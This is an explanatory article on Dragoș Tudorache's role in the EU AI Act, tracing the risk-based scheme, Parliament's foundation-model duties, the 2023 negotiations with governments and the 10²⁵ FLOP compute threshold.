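# Dragoș Tudorache on the EU AI Act, foundation models and existential risk

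## Tudorache's path to the AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament gave it final approval in March 2024. The law bans a short list of AI practices and sets conditions for others that could endanger people's safety or rights. It also places duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission's proposal did not include these duties. They were added while two members of Parliament, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache and the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, were leading Parliament's work on the law.

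### Career

Tudorache came to AI from law and public administration. He became a judge in Romania in 1997, at 22, and left the court in Galați three years later. Tudorache told a group of teenagers that he found the job fascinating but felt it limited what he could do, as Burcă reported in *Dragoș Tudorache tells young people that artificial intelligence should be viewed with optimism* in May 2026. According to the OECD's biographical page *Dragoș Tudorache*, he then built and led legal departments for international missions in post-war Kosovo until 2005. He next worked for the European Commission, first in Bucharest on justice and anticorruption, and later on large projects such as the Schengen Information System, a database shared by European police and border guards. Between 2015 and 2017 he served in Dacian Cioloș's government as head of the prime minister's chancellery, minister of communications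 and minister of the interior.

His interest in AI dates from his time as interior minister. In September 2022 he told Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, that as a minister he had read an article on how AI would change government, and that the idea had stayed with him. He also said he did not know much about the technical side. CSIS published the interview, which took place in Washington, as *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*. When he won a seat in Parliament in 2019, he made AI and its place in relations between the great powers his main subject. He became a vice-president of Renew Europe, the liberal group.

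Tudorache left Parliament in 2024, though some encyclopedia pages still list him as a sitting member. By May 2026 he was a diplomatic adviser in the Commission.

### The special committee on AI

Tudorache pushed for Parliament to set up a Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), and then chaired it. AIDA started work in September 2020. As a special committee, it could study AI and make recommendations but could not write law. *AIDA Adopts Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (Pingen, 2022) describes the committee's task as exploring how AI would affect the EU economy, analysing how non-EU countries approached AI, and setting out a way forward. Tudorache told CSIS that the committee was a good place for legislators to educate themselves.

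The committee adopted its final report, drafted by the German conservative Axel Voss, in March 2022. Bertuzzi (2022) reported that progressive groups thought the draft dwelt too much on international competition and on Europe falling behind. Much of this emphasis remained in the adopted text, the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), in which members noted that only eight of the top 200 digital companies were based in the EU. The report examines six case studies (health, the green transition, external policy and security, competitiveness, democracy, and the labour market) and recommends that legal requirements rise with the risk of each use. The full Parliament endorsed it in May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary of the *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*. The resolution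 also called for EU-wide coordination and enforcement of AI law.

The report is dismissive of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match or beat people at most kinds of thinking. It describes current AI as "no more than a tool" that can solve only clearly defined tasks in niches such as chess or image recognition. It says many fears about AI rest on "hypothetical concepts" such as general AI and superintelligence, and members recorded doubts that anyone could ever build such systems. They wanted legislators to deal with harms already visible, above all racial and sex discrimination.

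It is hard to tell from the report how far Tudorache agreed with this. He chaired the committee, but Voss drafted the report and the political groups negotiated its wording. The text does show where Parliament as a whole stood in the spring of 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT came out. This view of AI as narrow did not last long. In the plenary debate of June 2023, which the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023) reproduces in full, Tudorache said that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm".

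The committee probably mattered more for the training it gave members than for the positions it took. In the same debate, Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president, said Parliament's preparation had enabled it to settle some 3,300 amendments and work out rules on general-purpose AI, a task she called impossible for the unprepared.

### How the EU makes a law

Only the Commission can formally propose an EU law of this sort. Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must then agree on it. Each first settles its own position. In the Council, diplomats negotiate under whichever country holds the rotating presidency. In Parliament, the responsible committees name a rapporteur, the member who drafts and negotiates Parliament's position. Each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur to negotiate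 on its behalf. Two committees shared responsibility for the AI Act, so it had two co-rapporteurs. Tudorache, who told CSIS that he had pitched for the job, acted for the civil liberties committee (LIBE), and Benifei for the internal market committee.

Tudorache told CSIS that Parliament has a "carte blanche" to change the Commission's draft. The rapporteurs can rewrite the text as they see fit if a majority of the political groups supports them, so Parliament can add a subject that the Commission left out.

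Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators meet behind closed doors, with the Commission taking part, to agree on a single text in meetings known as trilogues. Both institutions then vote on the result. In September 2022 Tudorache hoped that Parliament would finish its position by the end of that year and that the trilogues would conclude by the end of 2023. Parliament finished about half a year late, in June 2023, but negotiators still reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the press release in *The Control of the Self and the Autonomous Virtual Collective Self* (2024). The Council approved it in May.

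### The risk pyramid

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. Tudorache explained it to CSIS as a pyramid. The top level contains uses that the EU bans, such as social scoring, where an authority rates citizens by their behaviour. The second level contains high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs. These stay legal, but the company has to document how the system works, explain this to users and register the system in an EU database. The third level is smaller and requires only openness, so whoever publishes a deepfake has to disclose that it is one. Everything else forms the base, including automatic translation, which AIDA had listed among its low-risk examples. Tudorache put the base at 80 to 90 percent of all AI and said that the law would not regulate it.

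The law still has the four risk levels. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine banned practices. The newest, AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, will be banned from December 2026. The high-risk uses are listed in an annex so that the EU can update them without revising the whole law.

The scheme depends on knowing a system's use in advance. That works for a CV-sorting program, which has one purpose that its maker knows and anyone can look up in the annex. But the same large language model can translate a menu, rank job applicants or write a fake news story, and its developer may never learn which use a customer has in mind. If the law ignores the model until somebody picks a risky use, all the duties fall on a customer who did not train it and may have no way to check what went into it. If the law treats the model as high-risk from the start because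 it could serve a risky use, nearly every general model is high-risk and the pyramid no longer distinguishes between them. In 2022 Tudorache told CSIS that AI comes under the law only when somebody gives it a risky purpose. Benifei acknowledged the gap in the June 2023 debate, saying that the earlier text had excluded systems like ChatGPT.

### What he wanted from the law

Tudorache bases his general case for binding rules on the EU's experience with social media. He told the teenagers in 2026 that the platforms had all agreed, at the EU's request, to deal with terrorist propaganda under a voluntary code, but ten years later were still not doing enough. He did not want to repeat this with AI. But he also described himself to CSIS as a liberal who did not want to stifle innovation, and most of what he asked for in that interview was meant to make the law less burdensome for companies.

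His biggest objection to the Commission's proposal was that it left enforcement to national authorities. Tudorache expected each of the 27 regulators to interpret the rules differently, as had happened with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, under which a company could get different answers in different countries. He also doubted that 27 governments could each compete with the private sector for people who understand AI. His amendments therefore proposed a European AI centre to apply the law uniformly, with a board of member states, and with developers and users of AI involved in its decisions. Voss, from a different party, raised the same worry about the GDPR in the 2023 debate. By December 2022 Tudorache had softened his position a little. In a talk that IEAI's *Governance* summarises, he accepted that national regulators would still be necessary, partly to support companies testing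 their products.

Tudorache got a split system. The Commission created an AI Office inside its own administration in January 2024, and the final Act gives the Commission, working through that office, sole power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. National authorities kept most of the other enforcement, including for nearly all the high-risk uses that Tudorache had been talking about. Member states have their board. Companies and civil society have an advisory forum, which is less than he asked for because it cannot make decisions. Central enforcement therefore came first for general-purpose models, which the Commission's proposal had not covered.

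An amending law, in force since July 2026, moved the system closer to what he wanted. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* explains that the law makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of any AI system whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside it, as well as of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. But the exceptions are wide, and national authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, courts, policing, border control and finance, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

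Tudorache also wanted a large network of regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments where a company tries out a product with the regulator before selling it. He gave CSIS the example of a developer whose software helps banks judge credit risk and who is unsure whether the law treats it as high-risk. In a sandbox, the developer could find out whether the full requirements apply. Tudorache wanted regulators to use what they learned in the sandboxes to improve the rules. He thought the Commission had treated sandboxes as something of an afterthought, and he wanted them nearly everywhere, down to the municipal level.

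The Act requires every member state to have at least one national sandbox and permits regional and local ones. The original deadline for the national sandboxes was August 2026, but the amending law moved it to August 2027, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The same law allows the AI Office to run a sandbox at EU level, with priority for smaller companies.

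He had more success with self-assessment, under which a company checks whether its own high-risk system meets the requirements, without outside certification. Some of his colleagues wanted outside certification as an extra guarantee, but Tudorache thought it too heavy a burden. His position was consistent with his distrust of voluntary codes, because the requirements are binding and only the checking is left to the company. The final Act allows self-assessment for most of the high-risk uses listed in its annex. The exceptions are some biometric systems, and AI in products such as medical devices, where older product law may already require an outside check. A company that wrongly concludes its system complies risks a fine. In an early 2024 interview with Governance Intelligence's sister magazine, Tudorache said the law had "very sharp teeth" and cited penalties of up to 7 percent of global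 annual revenue. That ceiling applies to banned practices; for breaches of the high-risk duties it is 3 percent.

It is still unknown whether self-assessment works. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including AI in employment, education and credit. Companies have therefore not yet had to carry out self-assessment for those uses.

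Parliament also split over whether to narrow the Commission's definition of AI, which critics said was so broad that it covered more or less all software. Tudorache wanted to stay close to the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. He told CSIS that the EU likes to think other countries will copy its laws, but that they would be more likely to copy this one if it started from terms they already used. The final Act follows the OECD's wording closely. It defines an AI system, in short, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

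ChatGPT plainly meets that definition, but the definition does not determine a system's level in the pyramid. In his December 2022 talk, a week after ChatGPT's release, Tudorache listed general-purpose AI among the terms negotiators had yet to define.

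## How Parliament added duties for foundation models

### Tudorache's view before ChatGPT

When Tudorache spoke to CSIS in September 2022, he thought the law should mostly leave makers of general-purpose software alone. Allen asked him whom the Act would regulate along the supply chain, from chip makers to the company that sells the finished product. Tudorache replied that the duties begin when software is given a purpose. A company that only writes code, and has not put it on the market, is "regulation free". The duties fall on whoever later feeds data into that code and applies it to a use the law lists as risky. He called this step a "significant change" and said Parliament was adding the concept to the text.

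Allen raised a harder case than untrained code, which cannot yet do anything. In his example, one company sells general image-recognition software, a second adapts it to find rust on machine parts, and a factory buys the result. Allen asked whether the second company was the right one to regulate, and Tudorache agreed. He added that this product should be exempt from the law because it does not affect anyone's personal interests, and that he was fighting for an exemption for such "industrial AI". His answer still implied that the first company would have no duties, although it was selling a finished product.

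OpenAI is in much the same position when another company builds a product on GPT-4. By June 2023 Tudorache was defending a text under which OpenAI would have had duties before it released the model, regardless of what its customers later did with it. He said in that month's debate that generative AI had taken him by surprise, which helps explain when he changed his mind but not why the developer should share the burden with the customer.

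Parliament's text gives a reason in one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law. The recital, in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), cites the complexity of foundation models and the downstream company's "lack of control" over how the developer builds them. This fits Tudorache's earlier reasoning. In 2022 he wanted to regulate the company that "has fed the data", and with a foundation model, the original developer has already done most of that.

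### The Council's version

EU governments addressed general-purpose AI before Parliament did. According to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024), Slovenia explicitly excluded it from the law when it chaired the Council in 2021. France reversed this in 2022 and gave general-purpose AI its own title in the text, which the Czech presidency then finished. The member states' ambassadors agreed on the text unanimously on 18 November 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). ChatGPT came out after that agreement and only days before ministers adopted the text on 6 December, so it was not the reason for the Council's rules.

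The Council defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends to perform generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition, question answering or translation, and that can serve in many contexts. If customers might use such a system for a high-risk purpose, or build it into a high-risk product, some of the high-risk requirements would apply to the system itself. The Council left the Commission to decide how they would apply, after a consultation and an impact assessment, through an implementing act, which is a detailed rule adopted under the supervision of the member states. Kutterer thinks this spared the governments a clash, because their views were diverging. She also points out a large gap in the rules, which a developer could avoid by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

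### From the March proposal to the June vote

Parliament was slower, which gave it time to react to ChatGPT. On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Tudorache and Benifei presented their own proposal on general-purpose AI. *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023) summarises it from Euractiv's reporting. The co-rapporteurs wanted external audits of a system's performance, predictability, safety and interpretability (how far people can understand why it produces a given output). Developers would also have to look for biases in their training data and document any risks they could not reduce. A company that substantially modified such a system would count as the provider of a high-risk one, which kept Tudorache's idea of a "significant change" from the year before.

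The committees had planned to vote on 26 April, but members postponed because of ChatGPT and similar systems, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. Tudorache and Benifei proposed further changes on 17 April, ThePrint reported. That same day, they and their fellow negotiators published an open letter on very powerful AI. The political groups reached a deal later that month. It included a duty to disclose copyrighted training material, which members had drawn up within the previous two weeks, according to a source familiar with the talks cited in *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI*, a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News. Some members had first wanted to ban the use of such material for training generative models altogether.

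The internal market and civil liberties committees adopted the text in a joint session on 11 May, as Euronews (2023) reported. The full Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Members voted on the whole law, so the result does not show how many cared about foundation models. Kutterer writes that the new rules caused disagreement between the parties.

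### Article 28b

Parliament put the duties in a new Article 28b and borrowed the term "foundation model", which Stanford researchers coined in 2021. Pinsent Masons' *MEPs’ EU AI Act proposals focus on ‘foundation models’* quotes the definition: an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The developer had to comply before putting the model on the market, whether it sold the model alone, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or gave it away under an open-source licence.

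The developer's first duty was to look for the harm that its model could foreseeably do to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, and to reduce these risks throughout development. It had to document any risks that remained. It could use only datasets to which it had applied "appropriate data governance measures", which meant checking the sources for suitability and bias.

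Under the testing duty, a model had to reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle. Corrigibility is a term from AI safety research for whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off. Article 28b mentions independent experts twice, both times after "such as", so using them was one suitable method among several. This is weaker than the external audits in the March proposal, probably because methods for outside audits of foundation models were, according to a recital, still under development.

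The remaining general duties were more administrative. The developer had to write technical documentation and clear instructions so that companies building on the model could meet their own obligations, and it had to keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years. It had to register the model in the EU database and set up a quality management system, though it could experiment with how to set up that system. It also had to design the model to save energy and to let its energy use be measured, but the energy-saving duty would begin only once technical standards existed.

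Developers of generative AI models also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. The summary could help copyright holders find out whether they had grounds for a claim, though the duty did not require developers to get their permission.

The committees' text allowed fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of annual worldwide turnover for breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*. Tudorache told the news service that the negotiators had looked at the penalties in the EU's recent laws on online platforms and digital markets, and wanted similar violations to carry similar fines.

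Parliament stated that these duties did not make a foundation model a high-risk system, so it did not have to place general models in the risk pyramid. The model had its own duties, and the pyramid still applied to whatever a customer built with it. But Kutterer notes that Parliament put the new rules in the part of the law on high-risk uses, which led to inconsistencies.

### A chatbot model and a recruitment tool

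Under Parliament's text, a company developing a language model for chatbots would have had to test the model before release for foreseeable problems, such as giving worse career advice to women or helping a user write threats. If it could not stop the model from inventing facts, it would have had to record this and explain it to customers. It would also have had to check its data sources, register the model and publish the copyright summary, but it would not have needed to complete the conformity assessment for high-risk systems.

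A second firm pays for access to the model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. Recruitment was on the list of high-risk uses, and Parliament had added the condition that a listed system must pose a significant risk. A tool that can keep people from getting a job would probably meet that condition. The second firm is then the provider of a high-risk system and has to document the tool, check that it meets the high-risk requirements, mark it as compliant and enter it in the database. This is the kind of company Tudorache had wanted to regulate in 2022.

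But the second firm cannot do all of this alone because it did not train the model, so the developer had to give it documentation, information about the model's capabilities, and technical access or other help. If the firm reached the model through an online interface, a recital called for this cooperation to last as long as the service did, unless the developer handed over enough for the firm to comply without further help. The two companies had to set out the details in a written agreement. Parliament also protected small firms against unfair terms imposed by a stronger supplier. For instance, a large developer could not reserve the sole right to decide whether its documentation was good enough.

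An employer using the tool also had to put trained staff in charge of oversight, keep the tool's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it was using the tool. Before first use, it had to assess the effects on people's rights, and it could not use the tool without a detailed plan to reduce the harms it identified.

### How existing models measured up

A day after the plenary vote, four researchers at Stanford University published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which tested existing models against the draft. They found 22 requirements for foundation model developers in Parliament's text and chose the 12 they could assess from public information. They scored ten developers, each on its flagship model, from 0 to 4 on each of the 12 requirements, for a maximum of 48. The two lead authors graded independently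 and agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. All four researchers then settled the final scores together.

No developer came close to full marks. BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience project led by the company Hugging Face, did best with 36 points. Tech Brew (2023) lists 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Anthropic's Claude, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous each got less than 10, according to Techzine's *Research*. Most developers did badly on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and testing. The draft required developers to explain which risks they had failed to reduce and why, but none of the ten did.

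Open and closed models fell short on different requirements. EleutherAI, which releases its models openly, got 19 of 20 points for disclosing its data and computing resources. Google's closed model, PaLM 2, got 11 of 12 on deployment, where open developers struggled because they cannot easily monitor a model that anyone can download.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible. They added up the higher of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement, for a total of 42 points. This shows that, for most requirements, at least one of the two companies was already complying. It is weaker evidence that a single company could meet them all, because the two had opposite release strategies, which earned them some of their points. The researchers thought that many developers could reach the high 30s or 40s with plausible changes.

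The scores also measure what companies had published, so a developer that tested its model thoroughly but disclosed nothing about the tests would score badly. The researchers wrote the grading scales themselves because the draft did not specify how to interpret its duties, and they warned that their reading was not a true legal interpretation. They also left out some of the most substantive requirements because too little public information was available, so full compliance would have been harder than the scores suggest. The results describe June 2023, and both the law and the companies' practices have changed considerably since then.

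### Objections from industry and open-source developers

Business groups had begun to object while the Council was still working on its text. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, said that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected mainly to the implementing act, because companies would not learn their obligations until after the law had passed. Large technology companies lobbied to keep their products out of the high-risk category, according to sources cited by Daily Sabah. The newspaper also reports that 51 percent of respondents to an industry survey, conducted before the Act became law, expected it to slow AI development.

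Parliament's text addressed some of these objections. It met Bitkom's main complaint by putting the duties in the law itself, although words such as "appropriate" left much to later standards. It also kept foundation models out of the high-risk category and excluded simpler models that developers train for a narrow set of tasks. The objection about the risk-based approach is harder to dismiss. Article 28b applied to a foundation model even if nobody ever used it for anything risky, which went against the principle Tudorache had defended in 2022. Parliament in effect replied that some risks arise during training, when no customer is there to deal with them. The recruitment example supports this, because a firm that rents a biased model may be unable to find the bias, let alone remove it.

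Meyer reports that critics of the Council's text thought it would burden open-source developers with too much legal liability. Parliament's Article 28b also covered open-source models. The Stanford results suggest that open developers would have found the disclosure duties easier to meet than closed developers would. The results offer little evidence of how burdensome the other duties would have been, such as running a quality management system or testing a model throughout its lifecycle. Parliament's text called for "proportionate" obligations only in its recitals, and Article 28b listed the same duties for a small research group as for OpenAI.

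## The 2023 negotiations with governments over foundation models

### The tiered approach

The uniform duties in Article 28b were dropped during the talks with EU governments. In October 2023 Spain, which held the Council presidency, proposed dividing foundation models into tiers. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by a trade body, the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, describes the plan. Every foundation model would have had to meet some transparency requirements. "Very capable" models, which the presidency wanted to identify by the computing power used to train them, would have had further duties. General-purpose AI systems with very large numbers of users formed a third category.

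The negotiators were considering regular outside testing and independent audits for the very capable models, according to *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group cites an estimate by The Future Society, a think tank, that about ten developers would have fallen into this tier.

On 24 October the negotiators reached a broad understanding on tiers. This was already a concession by Parliament, which had wanted the full set of duties for every foundation model. Tudorache had signalled this concession the day before, when Fleming-Jones, in *EU AI Act nearing agreement despite three key roadblocks*, asked him whether the rules on foundation models might disappear from the law. "I don't see any scenario in which it disappears," he replied. He expected the negotiators to narrow the definition to powerful models, such as the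 one behind ChatGPT, without reducing the responsibilities. He admitted that they were still looking for technical criteria to separate these models from the rest.

In early November he and Benifei proposed four criteria for what the negotiators now called "high-impact" models: the amount of training data, the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the computing resources, and performance on standard tests.

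### The breakdown of 10 November

At a technical meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and other large member states asked for the whole approach to be withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he would have given the law at most a 10 percent chance as he left the room, but that by the following Wednesday he was back to 50 percent.

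One option was to leave foundation models out of the law and regulate them later through a future EU body and implementing acts. Benifei mentioned this option on 15 November but said that delegating was "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Delegating would have brought Parliament's position close to the Council's 2022 text, which had also left the hard questions to the Commission.

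Tudorache called foundation models the "most difficult" issue in the talks and said there were "strong forces at play". He also said that the issue was linked to police use of biometric identification in public places and to the balance between national and EU enforcement, and that negotiators had to solve all three in parallel. Either side could therefore hold out on foundation models to gain something on policing.

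### The governments' case for self-regulation

On 18 November 2023, Germany, France and Italy, the three largest EU economies, circulated a two-page paper titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models and rejected the tiered approach.

The three governments started from the premise that the AI Act regulates uses of AI, "not the technology as such", because the risks lie in the uses. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters the same thing, as The Decoder reported, and so did 15 industry associations in a joint statement led by CCIA Europe. Tudorache also held this view in 2022. But the governments did not hold to it consistently. They wanted to secure foundation models against abuse, and they wanted developers to publish model cards, which are short documents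 on a model's abilities and limits. They suggested that the cards include the results of bias studies and of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These measures would make little sense if a model carried no risk until somebody chose a use for it.

The governments also worried that the rules would hold back European companies. The paper refers only to "European players" and unnecessary burdens, but France and Germany argued in the negotiations that companies such as the French start-up Mistral would suffer. This is a reasonable objection to Article 28b's uniform duties, since Mistral had only about 20 employees. It is a much weaker objection to tiers, because they put the heaviest duties on the most capable models, and American companies made nearly all of those in 2023. The governments may have been thinking of the models that Mistral and Aleph Alpha hoped to build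 later. They also left out the European companies that build products on other developers' models and would benefit from a legal right to information about those models.

The last part of the argument was that codes of conduct would be enough for now, since nobody had tested the proposed rules. Developers would have to publish a model card but would face no penalties at first. If they repeatedly broke the code's transparency rules and did not correct the breaches, the EU could set up a sanctions system after an observation period and an impact assessment.

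Tudorache had rejected this kind of arrangement two months earlier, in an interview with Axios about the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House. He again cited social media, where the EU had relied on a code of conduct on misinformation and learned six or seven years later that "solely with voluntary compliance you're not achieving anything". He accepted voluntary commitments as a temporary measure, but said they relied on companies' "own moral compass".

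The comparison is imperfect because social media companies were already moderating content when they signed their code, whereas in 2023 there were few agreed methods for testing foundation models. The governments therefore had some reason to worry about fixing untested rules in law. Their scheme was also stricter than the White House commitments because it made model cards compulsory. But Tudorache was complaining about delay, and a developer that ignored the code would have faced no penalty until the EU had observed the breaches, studied them and created sanctions, which could easily have taken years.

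### What the companies asked for

The companies' own documents show that they did not all want the same thing. Google's paper of October 2023, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, recommended rules for general-purpose AI only when somebody deploys it for a high-risk use, and a code of practice for the developers of the most advanced models. It also opposed any requirement for outside testing that applied regardless of identified risk. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models, but the summary of Google's paper rejects the tier for widely used systems and says that any extra tier for foundation models should depend on their performance.

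Microsoft was more willing to accept tiers. In a paper dated 13 October, four days before the plan became public, it asked for rules "focusing only on the most capable category of models". It had earlier asked negotiators to delete the references to independent experts. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its preferred wording beside the drafts of the three EU institutions.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl show Aleph Alpha insisting that the law should cover only applications. But the joint statement that the company supported on 24 October accepted documentation and internal red-teaming for all foundation models. It also proposed outside testing and independent audits for closed models, which their developers do not publish.

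These companies had very good access to officials. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in 2023, up to the autumn, 84 of them with industry. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in office, he had said "we need more regulation"; a year later he helped organise an open letter from 150 European companies against Parliament's text.

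It is harder to show that lobbying changed a government's mind than that lobbyists had access. The best evidence that it did comes from Stanislas Polu, founder of the French AI company Dust, who attended a dinner with President Macron. He wrote afterwards that he had been able to "say something one week" and see the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. But the French and German governments had their own reasons for wanting a domestic AI industry, so they might have opposed the rules without any lobbying.

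### From the compromise to the final votes

According to Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, the Commission responded with a text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. The Spanish presidency of the Council of the EU sent governments its own version on 28 November. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and described the duties as "very limited". All developers would have to evaluate and document their models, inform the companies building on them, and respect copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. The draft included the codes of practice that some governments wanted, but as a way for developers to show they were meeting these legal duties.

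In its note, the presidency also told governments that if they accepted the new rules on models, an AI Office would need to oversee enforcement centrally. This helped Tudorache in another of his three disputes.

Both sides were short of time. Spain's presidency ended on 31 December, and the European elections were due in June 2024. Tudorache called 6 December "the last date". If the talks had failed, the EU would have had no rules for foundation models for at least another year. That would have been worse for Parliament than for the governments that had asked to drop the rules.

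The final round began on 6 December and lasted 22 hours before the negotiators took a break. IAPP (2023) reported that by then they had provisionally agreed on general-purpose models, and that policing was the main obstacle. They resumed on 8 December and reached a deal that night. The member states' ambassadors approved the text in February 2024, and Parliament's two committees did the same before the final votes that spring.

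### The final duties

Every developer of a general-purpose AI model has four main duties under the Act: to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

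The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that others build on the model. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, shown in the last column below.

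| Subject | Parliament's Article 28b, all foundation models | Final Act, all general-purpose models | Final Act, extra duties for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify and reduce them | No duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Testing | Test throughout the lifecycle | Document any testing | Evaluate the model, including attempts to make it fail |
| Training data | Check sources for suitability and bias | Describe sources and selection | None |
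| Copyright | Summary of protected data, for generative models | Summary of all training content, and a copyright policy | None |
| Energy | Design the model to save energy | Document energy use | None |
| Cybersecurity | Appropriate level | No duty | Adequate level, for the model and its infrastructure |
| Serious incidents | No duty | No duty | Report them |
| Registration | EU database | No duty | Notify the Commission, which publishes a list |

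Parliament's main success was keeping binding duties for developers in the law that applied however their customers used the models. It also won incident reporting, a broader summary of training content, and higher maximum fines of 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Parliament's main loss was that developers of models below the top tier no longer have to look for risks or reduce them. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that "only a set of transparency rules remains" for these models, which is roughly right, though the copyright policy is more than a transparency rule. Parliament also lost the quality management system and the mention of independent experts, which Microsoft had wanted to delete. The duty to evaluate models, which still covered every model in the presidency's November draft, now applies only to the top tier. Tudorache's October forecast was therefore half right.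 The negotiators did narrow the rules to the most powerful models, but they also reduced the responsibilities for all the others.

The companies the governments had worried about were satisfied with the final law. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called it "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said it was "fine".

### Working out the compute threshold

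The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The threshold applies to the total number of operations used in training, regardless of how fast the computers were. The European AI Forum's statement mistakenly defined the unit as operations per second, which measures speed.

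A common estimate of training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Two models that Meta released in 2024 fall on opposite sides of the line. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

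6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a little under two-thirds of the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost four times the threshold, so Meta would have to notify the Commission. The two models were trained on nearly the same amount of data, so the difference comes from their size. With 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The formula covers only the main stage of training, so its figure is too low for recent models that go through a lot of further training.

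A model above the line is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that, exceptionally, it does not. The Commission can also place a model that falls below the line in the top tier, based on factors such as its size, test results and number of users. The presidency's November draft had treated 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a separate route into the top tier, but in the final Act this figure is only one of the factors.

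The November draft also set the compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the final figure of 10²⁵. Llama 3.1 405B would have been well below the draft threshold. The lower final threshold was a clear gain for those who wanted broad coverage, although Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only GPT-4 met it.

The Commission later used the same threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. According to Pinsent Masons, the test for a model with systemic risk is whether the modification uses more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. This quantifies the "significant change" that Tudorache had talked about in 2022.

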